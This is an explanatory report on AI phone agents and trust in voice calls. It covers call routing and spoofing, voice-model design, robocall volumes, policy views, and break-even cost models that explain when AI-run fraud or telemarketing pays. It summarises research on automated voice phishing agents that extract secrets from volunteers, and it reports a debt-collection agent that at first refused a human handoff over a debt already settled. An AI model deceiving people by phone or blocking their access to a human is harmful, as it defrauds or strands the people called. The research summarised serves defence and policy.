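# AI phone agents and trust in voice calls

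## How phone calls are placed and how an AI agent makes them

An AI calling agent is software that places or answers phone calls and holds a spoken conversation without a human operator. Businesses can use agents to confirm appointments or sell insurance, political campaigns to canvass voters, and criminals to pose as a bank or a relative. Automatic dialling is decades old, but earlier machines could do little more than play a recording. An AI agent can answer questions, respond to objections and keep a person talking, at a small fraction of the cost of a human caller.

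A person who picks up the phone has two quick clues to who is calling, the number on the screen and the voice on the line, and software can fake both. Regulators, phone companies and AI suppliers have responded with technical checks, rules on who may place calls, and tools that screen calls before the phone rings. Much of the public evidence on this comes from the United States, where the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), requires phone companies to sign calling numbers digitally.

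### The path of a call

Suppose a clinic runs a program that calls patients the day before an appointment. The program starts each call using the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), the standard computers use to set up and end internet calls. It sends a short text-based message called an INVITE, which contains the number to call, the number to display as the caller's, and the details the two ends need to exchange sound.

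The call goes first to the originating provider, the phone company that sells the clinic its service, which may own a network or resell someone else's. This provider is best placed to know who the caller is. In the United States, it normally vouches for the number by attaching a digital signature under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN.

If the originating provider has no direct connection to the patient's phone company, it hands the call to an intermediate provider, which may hand it to another. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules on phone companies, defines an intermediate provider as one that carries a call without originating or terminating it. When a call comes from abroad, the American company that receives it is called a "gateway provider". Each company deals with the companies directly before and after it and may know nothing about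 the original caller. Investigators therefore have to trace a suspect call backwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes. They ask the last company who handed it the call, then ask that company the same question, and continue until they reach the first company or a dead end.

The terminating provider, which serves the patient, checks the signature and decides whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it. If the patient answers, sound travels both ways in a data stream separate from the set-up message that carried the caller's number, so checking the number reveals nothing about the voice. According to the Congressional Research Service, STIR/SHAKEN covers only a call's routing data and cannot show whether an AI will speak once the call connects.

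### Why the number on the screen could be false

The network needs the dialled number to connect a call, but not the caller's number, which is included for the benefit of the person called. A call therefore connects just as smoothly if the caller's number is false.

On an ordinary home line, the phone company's switch supplied the caller's number, and the customer had little chance to change it. A business with a switchboard and a digital line could choose the number it sent, so calls from two hundred desks could all show the front desk's number. The phone companies along the route generally passed on what they received. Internet calling extended that freedom to anyone with a cheap account and some software. In SIP, the caller's number is a text field that the caller's equipment fills in. The originating provider could compare the field with the numbers it had assigned to that customer, but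 the call worked whether or not it did, and companies further along the route had nothing to compare it with.

Phone companies could not require every call to display the number of the line it came from, because callers have honest reasons to show another. The FCC gives the example of a business that displays its main contact number instead of the number of a line it uses only for outgoing calls. A doctor may call from a personal phone and show the surgery's number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its number altogether. American law therefore considers the caller's intent. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids misleading caller information when the sender means to defraud, do harm or wrongly obtain something of value. This rule punishes callers only after the fact, and only if they can be found. Mandatory technical checks came later. The FCC issued its first signing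 rules in March 2020 and gave large phone companies until the end of June 2021 to comply.

Spoofing, the display of a false number, continues despite those rules. In August 2026 the FCC told RGTN USA, a provider with a New York address, that it was carrying apparently illegal calls from abroad onto the American network (*Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic*, 2026). In some of these calls, the callers spoofed their numbers and posed as a private business to get internal e-mails from employees. A more everyday form is "neighbour spoofing", in which the caller shows a local number because people are more likely to answer one.

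### What is inside an AI calling agent

Part of an agent is ordinary calling software, which takes a number from a list, sends the INVITE and tries to detect whether a person or voicemail has answered. The rest is the speech system, which developers build in two main ways.

The older method runs three models in sequence. Speech recognition turns the person's words into text. A language model takes that text, along with the operator's instructions (whom the agent represents, what it should achieve and what it must not promise), and writes the next line. Speech synthesis turns that line into sound. The language model can also trigger other software during the call to look up an order, book a slot or transfer the call to a human.

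A developer can replace any stage of this chain with a better one, and the chain automatically produces a written record of the conversation. But it also loses information and adds delay. The original ChatGPT voice feature worked this way, and HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* says that information was lost between stages and that replies were slow and robotic. A transcript that reads "fine", for example, does not record whether the speaker sounded pleased or fed up. The delays add up because recognition has to finish before the language model can settle on a reply, and the model has to produce some words before synthesis can start. Engineers shorten the wait by overlapping the stages, so that the first sentence plays while the model produces the second, but some delay remains.

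The newer approach uses a single model that takes in and produces sound, so it can preserve tone of voice that a transcript would lose. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which replaced a chain of separate models, worked this way, but the person and the machine still spoke in turns.

### Delay and interruption

When one person in a conversation stops speaking, another starts within a fraction of a second. In *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani describe how the company built its 2026 voice system and explain why machines struggled to respond that quickly. A machine that takes turns has to decide when the other speaker has finished. In earlier systems, a very small model called the turn detector guessed when that was, and the far larger language model could start only after that.

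The detector relied mainly on silence, which is a poor sign that someone has finished speaking. A system that waits for seven-tenths of a second of silence before replying delays every answer by at least that long, and it still interrupts anyone who pauses longer to think or find a card number. No setting fixes both problems, because a shorter wait causes more interruptions and a longer one slows the whole call. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, a turn-based model could also mistake background noise or a brief pause for the end of a turn.

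These faults probably do more damage on the phone than in an app, because someone who opens a voice assistant has chosen to talk to a machine and will put up with its habits. Someone who answers an unexpected call can judge the caller only by sound, and may hang up after a second of silence following "hello?" Interruptions are just as hard for the agent to handle. If the person breaks in with an objection, the agent has to stop, keep track of how much of its sentence the person heard, and respond to the objection, but it should keep talking if the person only murmurs "mm-hm".

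On 8 July 2026, OpenAI added two "full-duplex" voice models, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, to ChatGPT. The term comes from telecoms, where it describes equipment that sends and receives at the same time. The models process incoming and outgoing sound continuously, so they don't need a separate turn detector. They are better at quick conversation than at deep reasoning. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the voice model passes harder questions to a reasoning model, GPT-5.5, in the background and keeps the conversation going, so a difficult question need not cause a silence.

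Such models matter for phone calls once outside developers can build on them. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, which the company described as its first voice model with GPT-5-class reasoning, and a companion model that translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13 while keeping pace with the speaker. In *Model Drop*, the newsletter writer handyai (2026) lists SIP, the protocol of the clinic's INVITE, among the ways to connect to GPT-Realtime-2, so a developer can join a phone call to the model without building much in between. The full-duplex version followed on 10 September, when OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* offered GPT-Live-1 to developers with telephony support and custom voices. By OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-Live-1 scores 30 points above the company's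 GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, a test of conversational timing. Good timing removes one of the easier ways to notice a machine, though it does not by itself make a caller persuasive.

### Recordings, conversations, clones and false numbers

News coverage often uses "AI robocall" for any of four different things. Each can occur without the other three.

| Feature of the call | What it means | An example with none of the others |
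|---|---|---|
| Prerecorded message | A machine dials and plays a fixed recording | A school plays the head teacher's recorded announcement of a snow closure, from the school's own number |
| Live AI conversation | An agent listens and replies | A clinic's agent rearranges an appointment in a stock synthetic voice, from the clinic's own number |
| Cloned voice | Synthetic speech sounds like a particular person | Someone who has lost the power of speech rings a friend and types replies, which a copy of their former voice reads out |
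| Spoofed number | The screen shows a false calling number | A human fraudster dials by hand and displays a bank's number |

A call can also combine a false number with a cloned voice. In August 2024 the phone company Lingo Telecom agreed to pay a $1 million penalty after it transmitted what the Congressional Research Service describes as spoofed robocalls that used AI voice cloning. Those calls played a message and held no conversation.

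The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main American statute on automated calling, restricts both "prerecorded" and "artificial" voices and generally requires consent before a caller uses either to ring a mobile phone. An AI agent's call is therefore a robocall under that wording, however fluent the conversation. Technical defences cover narrower problems. A signature on the calling number helps against spoofing, and a detector of cloned speech helps against impersonation of a known person. Neither catches a fraudster who rents a genuine number and gives the agent a stock voice.

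### How many automated calls Americans already receive

People in the United States received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service. The monthly total rose to just over 4.25 billion in June, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports just over 4.35 billion for July, more than 15% above the October 2025 low.

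All of these numbers are estimates from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. The company extrapolates from the calls it handles for its own users, according to its *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.2 Billion Robocalls in March* (2026). People who install a call blocker may well get more unwanted calls than other people, so the trend deserves more confidence than the numbers themselves.

The count also includes calls that people want, such as reminders from pharmacies and notices from airlines and schools. In July, telemarketing and suspected scams together made up 2.13 billion calls, or 49% of the total. Suspected scams alone were 27%, up from 24% in June, according to TransNexus' *Robocall trends in July 2026* (2026), a summary of the same data by a company that sells call-authentication software. That is about 1.2 billion suspected scam calls in a month. About 90% of all robocalls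 appear to originate inside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service cites research indicating that a significant share of the illegal ones, perhaps most, come from overseas.

Annual robocall volume has been fairly flat. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* puts it at roughly 50 to 55 billion calls for five years running, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The total for the twelve months to July 2026 was a little lower, at 48.7 billion. Conversational voice models improved a great deal over that period, but the index shows no matching surge in robocalls.

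YouMail's call total might not rise even if AI agents were spreading fast. YouMail sorts calls by purpose, so an agent selling loans counts as telemarketing, just as a recording does. Many sales and scam campaigns have also long used recordings only as a filter. The recording asks the listener to press a key, and a person in a call centre then takes over. An AI agent can do that person's job without increasing the number of calls.

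## Five views on whether the phone can stay trusted

Robocall counts don't distinguish between recordings, people and AI agents, so there is room to disagree about how agents will affect phone calls. Five views recur among security researchers, regulators, consumer groups and people in the phone industry. The first is that cheap AI conversation will make calls from strangers impossible to believe, and the second is that the change will be smaller. The other three are about whether the main defence should lie in the phone network, with the companies that supply AI and calling tools, or with the person who answers.

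### Cheap conversation will make unknown calls unbelievable

A fraudster in a call centre can talk to only one person at a time, and holders of this view expect AI to remove that limit. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) studied calls that trick people into handing over money or information in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They think the main risk at present comes from "the economics of automation" rather than superhuman persuasion. An agent only as convincing as a person is still dangerous if its operator can run thousands of copies. In a summary of the work, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers argue that even a 5% success rate over millions of automated calls would transform the economics of fraud.

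Evgeny Orlov, a Russian AI systems architect, expects the same thing, but on one condition. In ComNews' *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России* ("How AI Scales Up Phone Fraud in Russia," 2026), he argues that copying a voice now costs almost nothing, but conversation is expensive because the operator pays for every minute the model talks. Mass calling therefore still relies on scripted robots that listen for keywords and play a recorded reply, while fraudsters save live AI conversation for selected targets. Orlov expects that to change once a model costs no more per minute than one of the older robots.

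Written fraud may be further along. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed scam workers for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and concluded that most of the labour in romance scams is routine conversation that a language model could take over.

Honest callers would suffer as well. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, listeners recognised real human voices as human less than half the time. Being asked to judge the voices may have made them more suspicious, but people who suspect every unfamiliar voice will also suspect a clinic calling about an appointment.

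### The change will be smaller than feared

This forecast rests on three observations, though not all the people who made them share its conclusion. One is that people dislike hearing from machines. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found that people in the United States and Britain judged political outreach by AI more harshly than outreach by humans. They call this "an important constraint on the real-world scalability of automated persuasion". However, their respondents knew that the campaigner was a chatbot, and nobody phoned them. The constraint should limit a campaign that discloses its AI callers more than a criminal who hides them.

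According to Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse*, 86% of unidentified calls go unanswered, though Hiya sells tools to businesses that want people to answer. An agent cannot persuade people who don't pick up. But the figure also supports the gloomier forecast, because it suggests many people have already stopped trusting unknown calls. Operators of automated callers can also dial more numbers, since unanswered calls cost them very little.

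Third, phone fraud was flourishing before AI agents arrived. In Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026), a report of an industry panel, Josh Bercu describes scam compounds in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. Bercu runs the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspect calls to their source, and says scam losses are growing by roughly 25% a year. In Russia, where Orlov says scripts still dominate mass calling, the bank Sberbank estimates that fraudsters of all kinds stole 280 to 285 billion roubles in 2025.

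If gangs already have enough people to make their calls, replacing those workers with software may change little for the people they target. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that crime syndicates may prefer to keep a method that is "already highly profitable". How much money AI saves also depends on whom it replaces. Heiding and colleagues found human-operated fraud unprofitable at American wages, but gangs that coerce their workers pay them less than that.

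### Phone companies can repair the network

The FCC holds this view and has the power to act on it. In April 2026 its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the FCC was attacking illegal robocalls "at every point in the call path" to "restore trust in America's voice networks". Its proposals in May would tighten call signing and require phone companies to vet the companies whose calls they accept.

The best argument for repair is that a small number of companies seem to let in most of the illegal calls. By April 2026, 10,872 providers had filed descriptions of their measures against robocalls in an FCC database. David Frankel, head of the conferencing company ZipDX, told the commission that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls his company analysed, and 45 for 90%. Other samples could give different figures, but if the pattern holds, cutting off a few dozen companies would do more good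 than checking millions of callers.

Those companies stay connected because carrying calls is profitable. Numeracle, which sells caller-verification services, told the commission that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, cited the provider SK Teleco. Investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to it and informed the companies further along the route, but those companies kept accepting its traffic. The FCC wants to make accepting such traffic expensive. Commissioner Anna Gomez said the proposals would make clear that all the companies along a call's route are responsible for the calls they carry. She also wanted assurance that vetting would not erode consumers' privacy, after people asked whether buying a prepaid phone would require government identification.

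The approach has support beyond the commission. Forty-nine attorneys general have suggested improvements to the provider database, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. On 19 November 2026 the FCC went further and voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers. Mack (2026) links that decision to espionage as well as robocalls in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

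Some people who work on these defences expect less of them. Bercu told the Broadband Breakfast panel that some bad callers now obtain numbers legitimately, so their calls carry a valid signature. Joel Bernstein of Somos, a company that administers phone numbers, said call signing "was never meant to be a silver bullet". He wants to attach a cryptographic token to each vetted caller, so that a bank and its customer could recognise each other. This would verify the person or business using the number, as well as the number itself.

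### Suppliers should control what their tools do

Phone companies can see how quickly a number is dialling, but they generally cannot examine what the caller says. John Nelson, a telecoms lawyer, made that point to the same panel and concluded that phone companies must vet customers and learn the purpose of their calls. Advocates of supplier control apply similar reasoning to AI companies, whose software produces the speech.

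In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, accusing the voice-cloning company Speechify of letting users copy a voice from seconds of audio with little more than a ticked box to confirm consent. Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and data privacy, said companies "cannot continue releasing powerful AI tools without meaningful safeguards" and then disclaim responsibility for the fraud that follows. In Senate testimony the same month, Winters (2026) accused AI companies of marketing their tools "with little regard for foreseeable harm". The federation also lists a coalition's letter of 30 September asking Congress to hold companies accountable for products that facilitate fraud.

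Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED in April. She described AI companies as "on the frontlines" of protecting Americans from scams, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). Senator Gillibrand's office said in a statement that AI companies in general must include safeguards that protect older people from deception.

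Suppliers differ in how much they already do. According to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. In Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), an ElevenLabs spokesperson tells Hassan that the company has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including a block on cloning celebrities and public figures, and automated and human reviews.

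Most of these demands concern cloning, but a fraudster posing as a bank clerk does not need to clone anyone's voice. Controls on suppliers would have to cover stock voices, language models, calling software and rented numbers to stop that fraudster. They would also have to work when users remove the safeguards or switch to a supplier that has none.

### A voice should no longer count as proof

Orlov argues in ComNews that people should stop treating a familiar or natural voice as evidence of who is calling. He cites a 2025 experiment in which listeners took cloned voices for human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. An unexpected question can expose a scripted robot, which will return to its subject with stock phrases, but a sensible answer no longer proves that a person is speaking. In Orlov's view, the only reliable check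 is to hang up and call back on a number you already know.

Consumer journalists now give similar advice. Huffman (2026) recommends "a call you place yourself" in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, published on 1 December. Calling back protects against a spoofed number, but not if the original caller supplied the number to ring.

This view also favours screening calls before the phone rings and teaching people to notice pressure instead of synthetic speech. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* recommends that kind of teaching because participants who often used AI were no better than others at recognising an AI voice.

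The main advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on phone companies or AI suppliers doing their jobs. But the person being targeted has to do the checking, often while a fraudster insists there is no time for it. It also makes honest calls harder. A hospital calling from an unfamiliar extension may get no answer, and a patient who calls back may have to wait in a queue.

### Which views fit together

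The two forecasts conflict less if they describe different dates. Orlov thinks scripts dominate mass calling today and conversation will spread when it gets cheaper. He recommends calling back in either case. Heiding and colleagues warn about cheap fraud and demand that AI developers build safeguards users cannot easily remove.

Politicians and regulators also combine remedies. A month after her letters to the voice-cloning companies, Hassan and Representative David Schweikert wrote to AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, according to JBizNews' *Congressional Committee Asks Telecoms To Do More To Prevent Scams* (2026). The FCC, which also works on the network, issued guides in September for blocking unwanted calls on iPhones and Android phones, according to Smith's *FCC Rolls Out New Tools to Help Americans Block Robocalls* (2026).

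Network repair and calling back are harder to reconcile. Repair helps only if people start believing what their screens show, but calling back means believing nothing about an incoming call. If everyone always hung up and called back, an honest business would gain little from proving its identity. A workable compromise might be to use a verified name when deciding whether to answer, and to call back before sending money or giving out a password.

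### The questions on which they part

- How cheap must an AI conversation become before callers use it on everyone? Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI phone fraud is already profitable with some models, though their summary describes it as roughly break-even overall. Orlov expects mass use only when models match the price of scripted robots. The answer also depends on whether AI replaces a salaried employee, a coerced worker or a recording.

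- Does an AI voice persuade people on real calls? Dislike of machines matters less if people do not notice the machine, or notice it and comply anyway. Debt-collection calls offer a useful test, because a lender can count what borrowers actually pay.

- How much does a verified number reveal about the caller? The case for network repair is strongest if most harmful calls use false numbers or come through a few careless companies. It weakens as fraudsters obtain valid numbers from companies that follow the rules.

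- Can suppliers stop misuse without simply moving it elsewhere? Much depends on whether they can recognise a fraudulent customer or conversation, and on how easily someone they refuse can find an equally good tool.

- What will the people called do? They may ignore unknown numbers, let software screen them, trust verified names or call back. Each habit stops some fraud, and each also determines whether a legitimate stranger can still reach them by phone.

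## What an AI call costs and when it pays

An automatic dialler can ring thousands of numbers an hour, but until recently the caller had to pay a person to talk to whoever answered, and that wage determined which calls were worth making. An AI agent replaces the wage with a charge of several cents a minute. The other costs of calling remain, so the saving matters less to a caller who spends mostly on dialling or expects to be fined.

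### Machines dialled and people talked

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the older arrangement at a large Chinese consumer lender. During three blocks of time each day, the lender's computers call borrowers who have missed a payment. Human collectors wait, and when a borrower answers, the system passes the call to a free collector chosen at random. In the first days after a missed payment, the collectors' fixed pay came to 1.157 yuan (about 16 US cents) per minute on the phone.

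Press-a-key recordings save wages too, because uninterested people hang up before a human joins the call.

The number of telemarketers in the United States was falling well before AI agents could hold a conversation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 400,860 telemarketers. By May 2023 the Bureau counted 81,580, about 80% fewer. These figures leave out call centres abroad, so some of the work may have moved there rather than disappeared. The cost of an AI agent may therefore need to be compared with foreign wages as often as with American ones.

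### Why expensive conversation makes fraudsters choosy

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why e-mails promising a share of a hidden fortune were so easy to recognise, when a more believable story would have brought more replies. In one online collection, 51% of these e-mails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country, although many readers already associated Nigeria with fraud.

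Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that an absurd story helped the fraudsters by putting off people who would have become suspicious before paying, which left the few most likely to send money. Sending the first e-mail cost almost nothing, but each reply started a long exchange that took up someone's working time. With a believable e-mail, the fraudsters would have wasted that time on most of the people who replied.

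Suppose each conversation costs a fraudster C, and each person who pays yields a net gain of G. Talking to everyone is profitable only if the share of people who pay is greater than C / (G + C), because the gains from those who pay have to exceed the cost of talking to those who don't. If 1% of people would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. If C is close to zero, as it is for spam, a fraudster can profitably contact everyone.

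If a fraud nets $1,000 per victim and each conversation takes $50 of labour, the fraudster breaks even only if nearly 5% of the people who reply pay. If software handles each conversation for $1, one in a thousand is enough. The fraudster can then use a more believable opening and keep talking to people who have doubts, because a failed conversation costs little.

Fraudsters can also rank targets in advance by how likely they are to pay, and Herley worked out how far down the list they should go. In one of his examples, the ranking is fairly good, but conversation costs so much relative to the likely gain that the fraudster should pursue only 0.19% of the people who would pay. Under the same formula, making conversation ten times cheaper raises that share to about 5.2%, or 27 times as many victims.

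Herley also saw that his argument could be used against fraudsters. People who pretend to be interested and never pay reduce the share of real victims, and when victims are already rare, a small reduction can ruin the business. Software can now do this pretending, and *Game of Phones* (2026), which tests language models that keep scammers talking, estimates that each interaction costs $0.10 to $0.30. That is money well spent against a human scammer, who loses working time, but less so against an AI caller, which spends only a similar amount and can talk to someone else at the same time.

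### The break-even success rate

The same reasoning works for any phone call once it includes the cost of dialling. Let t be the average length of an answered call in minutes, and w the cost per minute. Let d be the cost per dial, including a share of the number's rental and any penalty the caller can expect. Let a be the answer rate, and V the gain from each success before subtracting calling costs.

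To reach one person, the caller has to dial 1/a times, which costs d/a. The conversation costs another t × w. If a share c of answered calls succeeds, each answered call brings in c × V on average. The caller breaks even when the two sides are equal, at a success rate of:

**c\* = (t × w + d/a) / V**

This is Herley's threshold with the cost of dialling added. His G is the gain after subtracting the conversation's cost, C, so V here equals his G + C.

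Suppose an answered call lasts three minutes, one dial in ten is answered, each dial costs $0.01 and each success is worth $100. For each answered call, a human caller at $0.40 a minute costs $1.20 in talk time and $0.10 in dialling, so 1.3% of answered calls have to succeed to break even. An AI agent at $0.08 a minute costs $0.24 in talk time and the same $0.10 in dialling, so it breaks even at 0.34%.

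An expected penalty of $0.05 per dial is equivalent to a $500 award on one dial in every 10,000. Because nine dials in ten go unanswered, this penalty adds $0.50 to the cost of each answered call. The AI agent then needs a success rate of 0.84%, about two and a half times as high as before. A human caller facing the same penalty needs 1.8%, so the agent's advantage shrinks from almost fourfold to about twofold.

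### Prices and wages in 2026

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports what such calls cost two years ago. The researchers built an agent called ViKing from commercial speech and language services and had it try to extract passwords and other secrets from volunteers playing company employees. The average attempt lasted 109 seconds and cost $0.385, or about 21 cents a minute. Synthetic speech accounted for 72% of that cost. The cost per success ranged from $0.50 to $1.16, depending on how clearly the researchers had warned the volunteers. All the volunteers had agreed to take the calls, so these figures include almost nothing for unanswered calls.

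Prices have since fallen. Retell AI's *Pay-As-You-Go Answering Service With No Contract* lists a default price of $0.11 a minute and a range of $0.07 to $0.31. The default covers the software that runs the conversation ($0.055), a language model ($0.04) and the voice ($0.015). ViKing's voice alone cost about $0.15 a minute, although its builders wrote their own conversation software.

Those three items exclude the phone line, which costs another $0.015 a minute in the United States, according to Cekura, a company that helps businesses make their agents reliable. Cekura calculates that Retell's cheapest complete set-up costs $0.088 a minute. An older Retell AI price list also includes charges of $0.005 for each dial in a batch of calls and $2 a month for each phone number.

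Developers who build their own agent can pay less. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists the company's full-duplex voice model at $0.05 a minute, and OpenAI charges separately for any reasoning model behind it. The per-minute charge covers silence and time spent waiting for the reasoning model, so t has to include pauses, such as a minute someone spends looking for a bank card.

The median American telemarketer earned $17.04 an hour, or 28 cents a minute, in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 41-9041.00*. A telemarketer who talks for half of a shift costs 57 cents in wages per minute of conversation.

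The table applies the formula to these prices, again with three-minute calls, a 10% answer rate and $100 per success. Each dial costs $0.007, made up of Retell's dialling fee and a phone number's $2 monthly fee spread over 1,000 dials. The line costs another $0.015 a minute for every caller.

| Who does the talking | Cost per minute, including the line | Cost per answered call | Break-even success rate |
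|---|---|---|---|
| American telemarketer who talks for half of each paid hour | $0.58 | $1.82 | 1.8% |
| American telemarketer who talks for every paid minute | $0.30 | $0.97 | 0.97% |
| Chinese debt collector, fixed pay reported by Choi and colleagues | $0.18 | $0.60 | 0.60% |
| Retell AI agent, default set-up | $0.125 | $0.45 | 0.45% |
| Retell AI agent, cheapest set-up | $0.088 | $0.33 | 0.33% |
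| Agent built on GPT-Live-1, before the reasoning model | $0.065 | $0.27 | 0.27% |

The break-even rate for Retell's default agent is 50% to 75% lower than for an American telemarketer, but only 25% lower than for the Chinese collectors, whose pay figure already allows for idle time.

List prices may also understate what a large company pays. Clouser (2026), in *Voice AI pricing*, says the published rate covers roughly 30% of the real bill, and that the rest goes to add-ons, legal compliance (which a criminal can skip), installation and supervising staff. On that estimate, Retell's $0.11 becomes about $0.37 a minute. This is more than a telemarketer's wage alone, but the table also omits the cost of recruiting, training and supervising human callers. Clouser's guide comes from Bland, a competing supplier with a reason to make other companies' prices look misleading.

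AI phone agents also make it easier for an operator to expand, which the price per minute doesn't reflect. Retell's older price list includes 20 simultaneous calls and charges $8 for each extra one, whereas a call centre has to hire someone to handle one more call at the same time.

### What large callers report

Debt collectors adopted AI agents early, and a few have published figures. Altur, a start-up that collects debts for banks, places more than 2.5 million AI calls a month, according to Futurism. It collected over $6 million in its first six months in Mexico using only AI agents, according to Y Combinator's profile of the company. The figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a return per call.

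ITWeb reports that Zoey, an AI agent used by the South African debt collector Nutun, made more than 1.8 million calls in a month and collected almost 7 million rand. At a demonstration, the company projected that Zoey would make about 90,000 calls, spend 230 hours talking and collect around 330,000 rand by the end of the day.

That is about nine seconds of talk per dial, which suggests that very few calls turn into conversations. If conversations lasted three minutes, about 5% of dials would lead to one. Each minute of talk brought in about 24 rand, well over a US dollar, and would cost a small fraction of that at Retell's prices. But some of those borrowers would have paid without a call, and Nutun has not said how many.

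Zoey makes 1.8 million calls a month to just over 80,000 accounts. That is about 22 attempts per account, or roughly one every working day. At half a cent per dial, the operator has little financial reason to stop calling.

Cheap calls also give companies less reason to check their call lists. Futurism, citing Wired, describes a Seattle man who got a call from an AI agent about a $266 dispute he had already settled. The agent at first refused to connect him to a human, but he eventually reached one, who confirmed that he owed nothing. A mistake like that costs the collector perhaps fifty cents, while the person called has to spend time correcting it.

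### Which calls become worth making

For telemarketing and debt collection, replacing a person with an agent pays if the saving on wages exceeds the loss from any drop in the success rate. At the prices in the table, the default agent saves about 52 cents per answered call compared with an American who talks for every paid minute. That saving covers a drop of about half a percentage point if a sale is worth $100, but only 0.05 points if a sale is worth $1,000. Agents should therefore take over low-value calls first, unless they persuade as well as people do.

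The Chinese lender's results fit that pattern. The AI callers Choi and colleagues studied collected less than humans did. Even after wages were subtracted, humans brought in more overall, but on small debts the two were about equal. Those callers dated from 2021 and 2022, before companies built agents on large language models, so the debt size at which humans become worth their wages has probably changed.

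Cheaper calls make smaller thefts profitable. If 1% of answered calls succeed, a fraud using the American caller in the table has to take at least $97 from each victim to break even, compared with $45 using the default agent. Frauds that take thousands of dollars per victim are already profitable with human callers, so for them the benefit of AI is that a gang can talk to more people at once.

Some small frauds may never move to the phone, because text is far cheaper. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had language models play both sides of a marketplace scam in which the seller offers free furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, or about 1.5 cents each, while an answered call from Retell's default agent costs 45 cents. Squire told the simulated buyers to want the furniture, so the rate at which they paid is little evidence of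 how often real people would pay, but the cost of the messages is realistic.

The formula also quantifies Orlov's argument in ComNews that scripted recordings still suit mass calling better. A recording already finds some of the people most likely to pay, and holding a conversation with everyone who answers costs about 37 cents more per person. If each success is worth $100, the conversations are worthwhile only if they add successes on at least 0.37% of answered calls. The agent therefore has to earn more than the recording would have, as well as cost less than a human's wage.

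Russian figures suggest that fraudsters could afford to experiment with AI calls. Sberbank counts about 5 million scam calls a day. If its estimate of all the money stolen in 2025 is spread over a year of such calls, each call brings in about 155 roubles, very roughly $2. That figure is too high for phone fraud alone because the total includes other kinds of fraud. Under the table's assumptions, Retell's default agent costs less than five cents per dial.

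In a political campaign, a success might be a donation, a completed survey or an extra vote. If one answered call in a hundred produced an extra vote, the default agent would cost $45 per extra vote and the American caller $97. Volunteers are unpaid, so a campaign with enough of them would save no money by using AI, although it could make more calls. The campaign would also have to subtract any votes it lost because people resented being called by a machine.

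### The costs that remain

A phone number that rents for $2 a month costs only 0.2 cents per dial if it lasts for a thousand dials. If phone companies block it or label it as spam after a hundred, the cost rises to 2 cents per dial, or 20 cents per answered call.

Some fraudsters get around limits on a single phone by using a phone farm, a collection of handsets or rented virtual phones that one person controls with software. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Human Security bought a farm kit, took it apart and estimated the cost of a working operation at $2,790 a month. Fraudsters also use these farms to create fake accounts and run romance and investment scams by message. If a fraudster used one only for calls, this fixed cost would favour large operators, because it would add 28 cents per dial at 10,000 dials a month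 but less than three cents at 100,000.

Human Security, which sells protection against automated fraud, says a bot can hold hundreds of conversations at once and replace compounds full of coerced workers. Insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about romance scams said this replacement had not happened by the end of 2025. They said scammers routinely used AI to translate and to draft replies, and there were also reports of language models making the first contact. The researchers had no reports of a scam run entirely by AI.

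A lower answer rate raises the cost of each answered call for everyone who dials. When 10% of calls are answered, dialling makes up seven of the 45 cents that an answered call costs with the default agent. At 2%, it makes up 35 of 73 cents, so a further fall in the price of AI would make much less difference.

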